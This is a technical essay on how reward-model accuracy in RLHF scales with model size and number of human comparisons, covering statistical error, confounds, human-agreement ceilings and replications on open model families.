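A slope applies only if the team counts comparisons the same way as the study that measured it. This is hardest when labelers rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than judging pairs one at a time.

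A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With 33,207 training prompts, the dataset had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. But many of these pairs add little, because if a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows.

One way to measure the overlap is to count possible outcomes. Nine responses can be put in 362,880 orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 unrelated choices could carry 36 bits. A stricter approach is to use only pairs that share no response. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, count K/2 independent pairs, rounded down, under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The three measures disagree about how much a team gains by asking for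 longer rankings:

| Measure | Ranking of four | Ranking of nine | Doublings | Predicted gain at 1.04 points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 6 | 36 | 2.6 | 2.7 points |
| Maximum information | 4.6 bits | 18.5 bits | 2.0 | 2.1 points |
| Pairs with no shared response | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 points |

Even the lowest prediction may be too high, because the helpfulness slope came from adding conversations, and longer rankings add no new prompts.

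The overlap also caused a problem in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it up to eight separate times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one update and averaging their losses:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × the sum over its pairs of log σ(score of the better response − score of the worse).

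Each update used 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs. The model processed each response only once, instead of once for every pair containing it. Ouyang and colleagues report that validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs gives a prompt with nine responses the same total weight as one with four, which is closer to counting prompts than pairs.

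A reward model can also fit the probability of the whole ranking, without splitting it into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves error bounds for both methods under the Plackett–Luce model, so splitting is a legitimate way to train on rankings, though it makes the dataset look larger than it is.

Rankings can still be a good use of labelers' time. A labeler who ranks nine responses provides up to 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per text read, compared with at most half a bit per text for judging a single pair. Ranking nine responses carefully is harder than choosing between two, so the advantage per hour is probably smaller. For a team considering rankings, accuracy per hour of labeling is a better measure than the number of pairs, which overstates the benefit.

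Conversations raise a similar problem. At about four comparisons per conversation, the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues used came from roughly 24,000 conversations. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective size of a sample whose members come in groups, which can serve as a rough guide here:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of comparisons, m is the number per conversation and ρ is the correlation between comparisons in the same conversation. If a team doubles the number of conversations, the effective number also doubles. If it makes each conversation twice as long, going from four comparisons to eight, the effective number grows only 1.5 times when ρ is 0.1 and 1.1 times when ρ is 0.5. The helpfulness slope is therefore a better guide for a team that plans to collect more conversations than for one that plans to collect longer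 ones.

The same distinction matters when designing a new sweep. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* increases the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt and no response in more than one pair, so every doubling adds the same kind of data.

A team could also pay several people to label the same pair. In the summarization project, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Three labels per pair cost as much as tripling the number of comparisons, which would add about 1.7 points of accuracy at that study's rate of gain per doubling. Stiennon and colleagues usually labeled more pairs instead.

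## Checking a reported slope before using it

WebGPT's exchange rate of 23 depends on a gain of 0.4 points per doubling of parameters. If the true gain were 0.2 points, the rate would be 512, and if it were 0.6, the rate would be 8. OpenAI and Anthropic published their slopes without standard errors, so a team using one has to estimate its error itself. Sampling error is the easiest part to calculate. The next step is to look for confounds, and then to consider how often people agree with each other, because this limits how accurate any reward model can be and so how far the trend can continue.

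### Sampling error

Suppose a reward model would order 70% of all possible comparisons correctly. Its measured accuracy on n independent held-out comparisons has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). Nakano and colleagues kept 5,500 comparisons for evaluation, which gives a standard error of 0.62 percentage points, so the measured accuracy would usually fall within about 1.2 points of 70%.

If the errors at different sizes are independent, the standard error of a fitted slope is

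standard error of one accuracy / √(sum of (x − x̄)²),

where x is the size of each model in doublings and x̄ is the average of those sizes. WebGPT's three sizes are 4.0 doublings below the average, 0.1 above it and 3.9 above it. The square root is 5.55, so the slope has a standard error of 0.11 points per doubling. A 95% range around 0.4 runs from about 0.2 to 0.6, which is where the exchange rates of 512 and 8 come from. The slope for comparisons has a larger standard error, 0.28 points for a single model size, because the datasets span only three doublings. But that is a much smaller fraction of 1.8.

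These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because researchers normally score every model on the same held-out comparisons. Two reward models that order a pair the same way are both right or both wrong, so the difference in their accuracies depends only on the pairs they order differently, where exactly one of them matches the labeler. If the models disagree on a share q of the n pairs and their accuracies differ by d, the standard error of d is √((q − d²) / n).

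"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports the numbers needed to try this. On pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer, the two reward models it studied most closely chose the same summary 78.8% of the time. The other 21.2% must split into 13.1% where the larger model was right and 8.1% where the smaller one was, because the larger model was 5.0 points more accurate overall. The published standard errors correspond to about 600 comparisons. The standard error of the 5.0-point difference is 2.7 points if the two accuracies are treated as independent and 1.9 points with the paired formula. Doubling the number of held-out comparisons would reduce the standard error by about as much.

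The same calculation for all three sets of Reddit summaries, weighted by precision, gives a gain of 1.4 points per doubling of model size, with a standard error of about 0.4. This is compatible with the sweep's 1.8.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends that developers publish the differences between models, the paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. None of the early sweeps did this. The table shows what pairing would do for a test set of 5,500 comparisons, if any two models differ on 21% of them:

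| Sizes compared | Doublings covered | Standard error per doubling, unpaired | Standard error per doubling, paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sizes, one doubling apart | 1 | 0.87 points | 0.62 points |
| 13 and 175 billion | 3.8 | 0.23 points | 0.17 points |
| 760 million, 13 and 175 billion | 7.8 | 0.11 points | 0.08 points |

Models of very different sizes probably differ on more than 21% of pairs, so the last row may be optimistic. A team can't settle a choice between two neighboring sizes by training both and comparing them on a test set like WebGPT's, because the expected gain of 0.4 points is smaller than its standard error (first row). Even with all three sizes, reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 14,000 held-out comparisons, nearly as many as WebGPT used for training.

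All of this assumes that the comparisons are independent, but Anthropic's 4,800 held-out helpfulness comparisons came from about 1,200 conversations. If comparisons in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of one accuracy rises from 0.66 to 0.75 percentage points, and if the correlation is 0.5, it rises to 1.05. One remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole conversations, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

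Recent papers suggest that the problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when evaluators sample several answers to each question. That figure is probably too high for reward models, which give the same response the same score every time. But if WebGPT's true standard error were 0.22 instead of the reported 0.11, the gain from parameters would be within two standard errors of zero.

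A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs with different random seeds. If repeated runs at one size had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the paired standard error of WebGPT's slope would rise from 0.08 to 0.12 points with one run per size. Averaging five runs at each size would lower it to 0.09.

The WebGPT team trained each model size on four amounts of data, which allows some of this averaging. But all twelve models were presumably tested on the same held-out comparisons, so combining them leaves most of the sampling error in place. Ouyang and colleagues took more care in one InstructGPT experiment, training reward models on five different groupings of labelers with three random seeds. They did this at only one model size, so the experiment gives no slope.

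### Confounds

A slope can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. The table lists the main ways in which the published gains could differ from what another team would see:

| Possible problem | Where it applies | Effect on the gain from parameters | Effect on the gain from comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less tuning of the smaller models | WebGPT | Too large | Probably small |
| A pretraining stage that helps only large models | Helpfulness | Too large for teams that skip the stage | Too small for teams that skip it |
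| One size of model wrote most responses | WebGPT, helpfulness | Could go either way | Unclear |
| Removal of close comparisons | Helpfulness, perhaps summarization | Too large | Too large |
| Accuracy read partway through one training run | Helpfulness | Probably small | Probably too large |
| The same labelers in training and testing | Probably all three | Unclear | Too large for teams with other users |

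WebGPT's slope is so shallow that uneven tuning could change it a lot. If better settings would have added 1 point at 760 million parameters, half a point at 13 billion and nothing at 175 billion, the gain per doubling of model size would fall from 0.4 to about 0.27 points. Matching the gain from doubling the comparison data would then take a model nearly 100 times larger. A team can check for this by tuning the smallest model as thoroughly as the largest, and the smallest model also takes the least compute to tune.

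Bai and colleagues used the extra pretraining stage at every model size, so their slopes should be a fair guide for any team that does the same.

The effect of which model generated the responses is harder to predict. In both WebGPT and Anthropic's data, most responses came from models of the largest size. If small reward models are worse at interpreting text from much larger models, extra size will help more in these sweeps than it would for a team with a small policy. But the responses may also have been similar in quality and therefore hard for both labelers and reward models to rank, which would make both slopes too shallow. In the summarization study, labelers agreed with each other on about 69% to 71% of pairs from ordinary summarizers but only 60% (with a standard error of 6 points) of pairs from the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

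Removing close comparisons makes both slopes steeper by about the same factor. Suppose a label matches the correct choice with probability t, and the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. If the model improves by g points at finding the correct choice, its measured accuracy rises by only (2t − 1) × g. In the summarization study, if the researchers' own choices are correct, t is about 80% for the confident labels used to select reward models and 73% for the whole training set. That makes 2t − 1 about 0.60 for the confident labels and 0.46 for the whole set.

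If the sweep used only the confident labels, its slopes would therefore be about 1.3 times as steep as on the full set. On the full set, the gain from parameters would be 1.4 points instead of 1.8, and the gain from comparisons would be 0.8 instead of 1.1. The three sets of Reddit pairs also give an estimate of 1.4 for the gain from parameters, but its standard error is too large to show whether the sweep used only the confident labels.

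Anthropic left out all comparisons with the weakest level of preference. If these were a fifth of the total and no reward model could predict them better than chance, the accuracy gain from adding parameters would be 0.39 points on all comparisons instead of 0.49.

Checking the bias in a curve from a single run, like Anthropic's, takes fairly little computation. Training a separate, well-tuned model on 10,000 comparisons takes an eighth of the computation needed for 80,000, and the difference between its accuracy and the curve's accuracy at 10,000 is the bias at that point.

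The InstructGPT experiment with five groups of labelers gives a rough idea of how much labelers' habits could inflate the gain from more comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for labelers in the held-out group, so about 2.8 points came from training on the particular labelers. In WebGPT, the implied gain from increasing 2,000 comparisons to 16,000 is 5.4 points. If 2.8 of those points came from learning labelers' habits, only about 0.9 points per doubling would carry over to new people. This is probably close to the worst case, because a model can learn some habits from the first 2,000 comparisons.

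### The accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given that people disagree. The agreement rate gives a lower and an upper limit on this ceiling, but not its exact value.

Take one pair of responses, and let m be the share of people who prefer the more popular one. The best any predictor can do is to choose that response, which will match a randomly chosen person with probability m. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². It helps to write m as (1 + d)/2, where d is the margin, 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The chance of agreement then becomes (1 + d²)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

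agreement rate a = (1 + average of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2.

The first equation means that the average of d² is 2a − 1. Because d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. Putting this into the second equation gives a ceiling of at least a. For the upper limit, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

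a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With an agreement rate of 73%, the ceiling on reward model accuracy lies between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if people split 84 to 16 on every pair.

The formula assumes that both people come from the same group. When a study reports agreement between two groups, only the lower limit holds. If a researcher matches crowdworkers' choices 63% of the time, the best predictor of those choices must be at least 63% accurate. The upper limit can fail because the crowdworkers may agree with each other more than 63% of the time.

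| Comparisons | Who agreed | Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization, training set | Labelers with each other | 72% | 72% to 83% |
| Summarization, one summarizer's pairs | Researchers with each other | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| Summarization, the same pairs | Labelers with researchers | 77% | At least 77% |
| WebGPT | Labelers with each other | 73% | 73% to 84% |
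| WebGPT | Labelers with researchers | 74% | At least 74% |
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| InstructGPT | Other labelers with each other | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | At least 63% |

Some of these agreement rates are uncertain. The 73% between researchers has a standard error of 4 points. WebGPT's labelers could call two answers equally good, and Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral label paired with a non-neutral one as half an agreement. If they counted two neutral labels as full agreement, WebGPT's 73% is slightly too high for the formula, which has no neutral option. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 examples. Its preference model was several points less accurate on these than on the full test set, so people may have agreed more on the rest.

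The share of noisy labels can be lower than the rate at which labelers disagree, though the two are easy to confuse. If a noisy label is one that picks the less popular response, 75% agreement implies that 15% to 25% of labels are noisy, and 60% agreement implies 28% to 40%. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), a paper on a reward model made of several specialized parts, takes agreement rates of 60% to 75% to mean that at least 25% of labels are noise, but at 75% agreement, 25% is the maximum.

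*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a similar limit for tasks whose correct answers nobody can observe. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the mean agreement rate, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves. With many annotators and 73% agreement, this limit is about 85%. It applies to the annotators' own accuracy, while the ceiling here applies to how well a model can predict their judgments.

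### Narrowing the range with repeated labels

A range of 11 points is too wide to be much use. A team can narrow it by having several people label the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues did this for some of the pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer. One labeler matched another on 68.6% of those comparisons, so the limits are 69% and 80%. The majority choice of at least three labelers matched another labeler 74.4% of the time, which raises the lower limit to 74%.

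The majority's advantage also suggests that people often leaned one way on a pair without being unanimous. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, three labelers would predict a fourth no better than one does, and the figure would have stayed at 68.6%. If every pair split people 80.5 to 19.5, the majority of three would match a fourth person 74.4% of the time. That equals the measured figure, but partly by luck, since the measurement has a standard error of 2 points and some of the groups may have been larger than three. Still, the match suggests that the ceiling is closer to 80% than to 69%. The researchers' choices matched labelers' 77.7% of the time on these pairs, which also suggests a higher ceiling, although the pairs that researchers labeled may have been easier.

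With only a few labels per pair, the estimate of a typical person's accuracy depends on how it is calculated. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, had five people judge each pair. It estimates a typical person's accuracy as the average share of the five who sided with the majority, which was 74.1%. But each person's vote helps decide the majority, so five people choosing at random would average 68.8% on this measure, even though the true ceiling would be 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines the same kind of bias in emotion labels and notes that earlier work on disagreement had mostly ignored it.

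The ceiling also depends on whether each held-out label records one person's choice or a majority vote. If every pair splits people 84 to 16, a perfect predictor matches a single label 84% of the time but the majority of three labels 93% of the time. The same reward model will therefore look more accurate when tested against majority votes than against single labels, and the slope across model sizes will be steeper. An accuracy above the ceiling usually indicates a problem. *TASTE* treats anything above 78% on its data as suspect, most likely a sign that test examples have leaked into training or that the labels don't match the task.

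*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that a small gap between a reward model's scores is a poor sign that people disagree about a pair, so a team without repeated labels can't estimate the ceiling well from those gaps. The reward models it tested scored the two responses about as far apart on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

### What it means to match a single person

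Stiennon and colleagues remark that their 6.7-billion-parameter model approaches the accuracy of a single human, but this is well below the highest accuracy a model could reach, so a larger model may still improve on it. If every pair of responses splits people 80 to 20, two people agree only 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular response is right 80% of the time. A person's choices reflect their own mistakes and unusual tastes. A reward model trained on many people's choices can average these out, so it can predict a labeler's choices better than another labeler can.

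This seems to have happened with the summarization reward model. These are the agreement rates on the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer's pairs:

| Predictor | Agreement with a labeler | Agreement with a researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One labeler | 68.6% | 77.7% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Majority of several labelers | 74.4% | 84.4% |

The reward model did slightly better than one labeler in both columns, although the differences are within the margin of error. It did worse than several labelers together. The ceiling was near 80%, so it could have gained about 9 more points in the first column. Similarly, InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

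Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is an even weaker standard, because its researchers and crowdworkers may have been looking for different things. The preference model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, but it had trained on the crowdworkers' choices, so this doesn't show that it had better judgment.

### Extending the line

The table shows where each study's straight line would cross its ceiling if a team increased only the parameters or only the comparisons. The starting accuracy for WebGPT is an assumption. The first ceiling for helpfulness is based on an assumed agreement rate of 63% between crowdworkers, and the second on a rate of 73%.

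| Study | Starting point | Assumed ceiling | Parameters at the crossing | Comparisons at the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization | 70.8% with 6.7 billion parameters and 64,000 comparisons | 80% | 230 billion | 21 million |
| Helpfulness | 71.5% with 52 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons | 75% | 7 trillion | 800,000 |
| Helpfulness | The same | 84% | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 320 million |
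| WebGPT | 70% with 175 billion parameters and 16,000 comparisons | 84% | 6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 million |

The summarization slope for parameters would reach the accuracy ceiling first, at only 18 times the size of the largest model in the sweep. At 175 billion parameters, the size of WebGPT's largest reward model, the line predicts 79% accuracy, which would require picking the more popular summary in nearly every pair. The gain of 1.8 points per doubling must therefore shrink well before that size. WebGPT's slope for parameters is too shallow for the ceiling to matter in practice, but its slope for comparisons would reach 84% with about 220 times as much data.

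Accuracy is more likely to level off gradually than to follow the line up to the ceiling and stop. One simple possibility is that each doubling closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Starting from 70.8% with a ceiling of 80%, a first gain of 1.8 points closes about a fifth of the gap, and later doublings add less and less:

| Parameters | Straight line | Fixed fraction of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
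| 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 27 billion | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| 107 billion | 78.0% | 76.1% |
| 429 billion | 81.6% | 77.5% |

After two doublings, the predictions differ by only 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 5,500 comparisons. A sweep over that range could easily look log-linear even if the gain per doubling was already falling. After six doublings, the predictions differ by 4 points, and the straight line is above the ceiling.

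The line also fails when extended downward, because accuracy can't stay below 50% for long unless the model has learned the labels backwards. WebGPT's slope for comparisons, extended down from an assumed accuracy of 70%, reaches chance at about seven comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with artificial labels, reward models were still close to chance with 2,000 comparisons. Accuracy probably stays nearly flat at first, rises quickly and then levels off, so the average slope depends on which part of the curve a sweep covered.

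A team that has checked the other sources of error can reasonably trust a published slope for one or two doublings beyond the tested range. Two doublings would reach reward models of about 50 billion parameters in the summarization study and about 200 billion in Anthropic's. Anthropic's study used roughly 91,000 training comparisons, so two doublings of the data would reach about 360,000.

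## Testing the slopes on other models and data

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their sweeps on private models, so outsiders could not repeat them exactly. Since 2023, other teams have trained reward models of several sizes, mostly from open model families. A larger model was nearly always more accurate than a smaller one trained on the same comparisons, but the gain per doubling of model size varied even more than in the early papers.

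### A replication on the summarization comparisons

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, came closest to a replication. They rebuilt OpenAI's summarization project with Pythia models and trained each size on the released comparisons with four random seeds:

| Parameters | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Gain per doubling since the previous size | Accuracy on news summaries | Gain per doubling since the previous size |
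| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 62.8% | | 62.7% | |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 2.8 points | 66.5% | 2.6 points |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 1.5 points | 68.6% | 1.6 points |

Accuracy rose from the smallest model to the largest by an average of 2.2 points per doubling of model size on Reddit and 2.1 on news, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.8. The models were trained only on Reddit comparisons, so the gain from size carried over to news almost in full. On Reddit, accuracy at a given size had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points across seeds, so chance differences between training runs can't explain why the gain shrank.

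The gain from 1 to 2.8 billion parameters may overstate the effect of model size, though. Huang's team used one learning rate for all three sizes, whereas OpenAI tuned it. OpenAI's rate was five times the team's for its 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, but less than twice the team's for its 6.7-billion-parameter one. The smallest Pythia model may therefore have learned too little from its single pass over 92,858 comparisons. It also agreed with GPT-3.5, which the team used as an extra judge, on only about 40% of pairs, while the two larger models agreed on 73% and 77%. The gain from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters is probably the better guide. At 1.5 points per doubling, it matches the average gain between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters in OpenAI's appendix.

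Huang and colleagues also give accuracy for each batch of comparisons that OpenAI collected. The largest model was more accurate than the smallest in 14 of 16 batches, but the size of the gain varied widely. In one batch accuracy rose from 50.8% to 65.3%, or 5.2 points per doubling, and in another it fell from 77.1% to 74.5%. A team that tested on only one or two of these batches could therefore have reported anything from a steep gain to a small loss. The held-out comparisons were more varied than the training ones, with 241 different pairings of summary sources compared with 47.

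The same table gives accuracy for each rating on OpenAI's nine-point scale. The researchers take a rating of 1 to mean very low confidence and find it strange that accuracy there is so high. A simpler explanation is that the scale ran from one summary to the other, so that 1 and 9 both mark confident choices. The table has no rating of 5, and the largest model's accuracy is lowest at 4 and 6. On that reading, the ratings can be paired up and averaged:

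| Ratings | Strength of preference | Accuracy at 1 billion | Accuracy at 6.9 billion | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 9 | Strongest | 69.4% | 78.0% | 3.1 points |
| 2 and 8 | | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.6 points |
| 3 and 7 | | 60.2% | 66.5% | 2.3 points |
| 4 and 6 | Weakest | 57.2% | 58.5% | 0.5 points |

Increasing model size improved accuracy about six times as much on the clearest pairs as on the closest ones. A published slope therefore depends on how many close pairs the team removed.

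### Growing datasets

While developing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on a growing set of comparisons, which its annotators delivered in weekly batches. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, and accuracy had not leveled off by the time Meta had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, 22 times as many as OpenAI released for summarization.

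Meta shows these trends only on a graph and gives no figure for the gain per doubling. The weekly batches also changed as the chat models improved, because annotators compared responses from the newer versions. Meta wanted this because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it trained on. Some of the benefit of later batches may have come from these newer responses.

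One of Meta's results provides a rough check on Anthropic's formula. Meta's final helpfulness reward model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which is what the formula predicts for 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. But Meta had 2.9 million comparisons available, including public ones, and probably used more than a million of them. The formula predicts a gain of 3.8 points from increasing the number of comparisons from 80,000 to a million. Comparisons from other sources evidently helped less on this test than the same number of Anthropic's own would have.

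*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compared the benefit of more data across four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples: Anthropic's comparisons, votes between chatbots, a safety set, and UltraFeedback, which an AI model labeled. The safety set had the highest average gain, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling of the data, depending on the reward model. Even the low end exceeds WebGPT's 1.8. Reward models needed at least half of the safety set to reach 95% of their final accuracy, compared with a quarter or less of Anthropic's.

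The larger models gained less from each doubling of the data, so a team that starts from a strong pretrained model may get most of its gain in reward model accuracy from its first few thousand comparisons.

The study also tested the effect of bad labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. On Anthropic's data, a 350-million-parameter model kept 89% of its original accuracy, while a 7-billion-parameter model kept 79%. Models that started at 70% accuracy would fall to 62% and 55%, respectively. An accuracy of 55% is close to guessing, although the paper describes reward models as robust to noise. This 7-billion model kept the smallest share of its accuracy on three of the four datasets, so noisy labels may cancel much of the advantage of a larger model. A version already trained for chat kept 93% on Anthropic's data, perhaps because its earlier training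 had included some of the same comparisons.

### Accuracy on human choices

Several later studies trained more than one size and tested the models on choices made by people:

| Models | Test | Smallest | Largest | Doublings | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 68.9% | 2.8 | 2.2 points |
| Llama chat models, 7 and 13 billion | Anthropic's comparisons | 71.7% | 72.0% | 0.9 | 0.4 points |
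| Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion | Votes between chatbots | 65.3% | 70.6% | 3.7 | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1 to 8 billion | Votes between chatbots | 66.6% | 77.3% | 3.0 | 3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 72 billion | The same votes, corrected for length and formatting | 66.2% | 68.1% | 3.4 | 0.6 points |

The Llama chat results come from Qin and colleagues, who also tested small Pythia models on the WebGPT and summarization data. The Llama slope of 0.4 points on Anthropic's data is close to the 0.49 in Anthropic's formula, but the two models differ by only 0.36 points in total, which could easily be noise. The test data also included harmlessness comparisons, which the formula doesn't cover.

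The Qwen3 and Llama 3 figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose reward models were all trained on the same 26 million pairs. That is about 400 times as many as in OpenAI's summarization study, yet the Qwen3 models gained 1.4 points per doubling of parameters. The gain was about 1.5 points per doubling up to 4 billion parameters and 1.1 from 4 to 8 billion.

The Llama results were quite different. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then by 8.2 between 3 and 8 billion. Meta released the 8-billion model as part of Llama 3.1 and the two smaller ones as part of Llama 3.2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama reward model was 6.7 points more accurate than the Qwen3 one. At the Qwen3 slope, a model would have to be about 26 times as large to gain 6.7 points. A team choosing a reward model should probably compare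 pretrained models of the same size before paying for a larger one.

The Qwen2.5 row comes from Wang and colleagues. It uses their models trained on 800,000 comparisons, without the extra stage on web pairs. These models gained less than half as much as the Qwen3 models on the same votes. Accuracy may level off above 8 billion parameters, since the Qwen3 sweep ends about where the Qwen2.5 sweep begins. But Skywork's much larger training set or the correction for length and formatting could also explain part of the difference.

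Wang's team found no clear trend on tests of subjective preference when they trained models on web pairs alone. Their 72-billion-parameter model predicted human votes no better than the 7-billion one until they corrected for style. Length and formatting influenced the larger model's scores less than the smaller one's, but they apparently do influence many voters, so a reward model can lose accuracy on such a test by becoming less biased.

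Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, covered the widest range of sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 reward models from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, or 7.2 doublings, and tested them on Chinese responses that people had ranked. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of training pairs. Starting from a model trained to follow instructions, rather than a plain pretrained model, made no significant difference. The paper gives the values only on graphs.

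Absolute accuracy on this test is hard to compare with that in the early papers. For each prompt, annotators compared three responses at a time, in five overlapping groups. If their choices ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the team treated all three as tied and dropped those pairs. This removed some of the comparisons on which people disagreed most, which probably helps explain why the team's best reward model reached 83% to 86% accuracy.

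The same project shows that the number of comparisons alone can be a poor guide to accuracy. About 38,000 human comparisons gave 85.2% accuracy on prompts from public datasets, while about 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave only 77.8%. Filtering the GPT-4o labels with a reward model trained on the human ones, and balancing the data for length, raised this to 83.7%. Some of the human data's advantage may come from being annotated by the same procedure as the test data.

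### Scores on public benchmarks

Most recent papers report scores on public benchmarks instead of held-out comparisons from the training source. These benchmarks often use answers that someone can check, or pairs built to expose a particular weakness, so they measure something different from agreement with labelers. The four Qwen3 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* show how much the slope depends on the test:

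| Test | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes between chatbots | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 1.4 points |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 1.6 points |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 1.8 points |
| PPE Correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 1.8 points |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 2.2 points |
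| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 2.3 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 4.5 points |

The models and training data are the same in every row, but the gain per doubling of model size ranges from 1.4 to 4.5 points. RewardBench 2 has the steepest slope, partly because a model usually has to pick the best of several responses, which puts chance below 50% and leaves scores more room to rise. Scores on the original RewardBench are already close to the maximum. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 0.3 points there and 2.7 on RewardBench 2.

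RM-Bench groups its pairs by how well style indicates the better response. On the easy pairs, where the better response also looks better, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 1.6 points higher than the 0.6-billion one. On the hard pairs, where the worse response looks better, it scored 15.3 points higher, or 4.1 per doubling of model size. In OpenAI's summarization study, by contrast, the larger reward model was just as biased towards longer edits as the smaller one. Training on Skywork's pairs may have helped its larger models rely less on style in a way that training on OpenAI's comparisons could not. An average slope can hide a large gain on the hard pairs, which matter most to a team worried about style.

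*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. Its reward models read both responses, write out criteria or solve the problem themselves, and then name the better response instead of giving a score. Their average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 73.9% at 7 billion parameters to 77.8% at 14 billion and 81.2% at 32 billion, or 3.3 points per doubling. A second set, built from models already trained to reason, rose from 69.2% to 79.6% and 81.5% at the same sizes, with 10.4 of the 12.3 points gained in the first doubling.

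Reasoning before answering raised accuracy about as much as doubling the model's size. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to give only its answer averaged 77.4%, slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter model that reasoned first. Writing out the reasoning also takes much more computation, so parameter count understates how much these models use for each judgement.

Chen and colleagues remark that size showed no advantage in some earlier reward models, where versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. Their own table makes the evidence look weak:

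- InternLM2's 7-billion reward model had a higher average than the 20-billion one, 73.9% to 73.6%. But the larger model won on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and fell behind only because it did 4.2 points worse on RMB.
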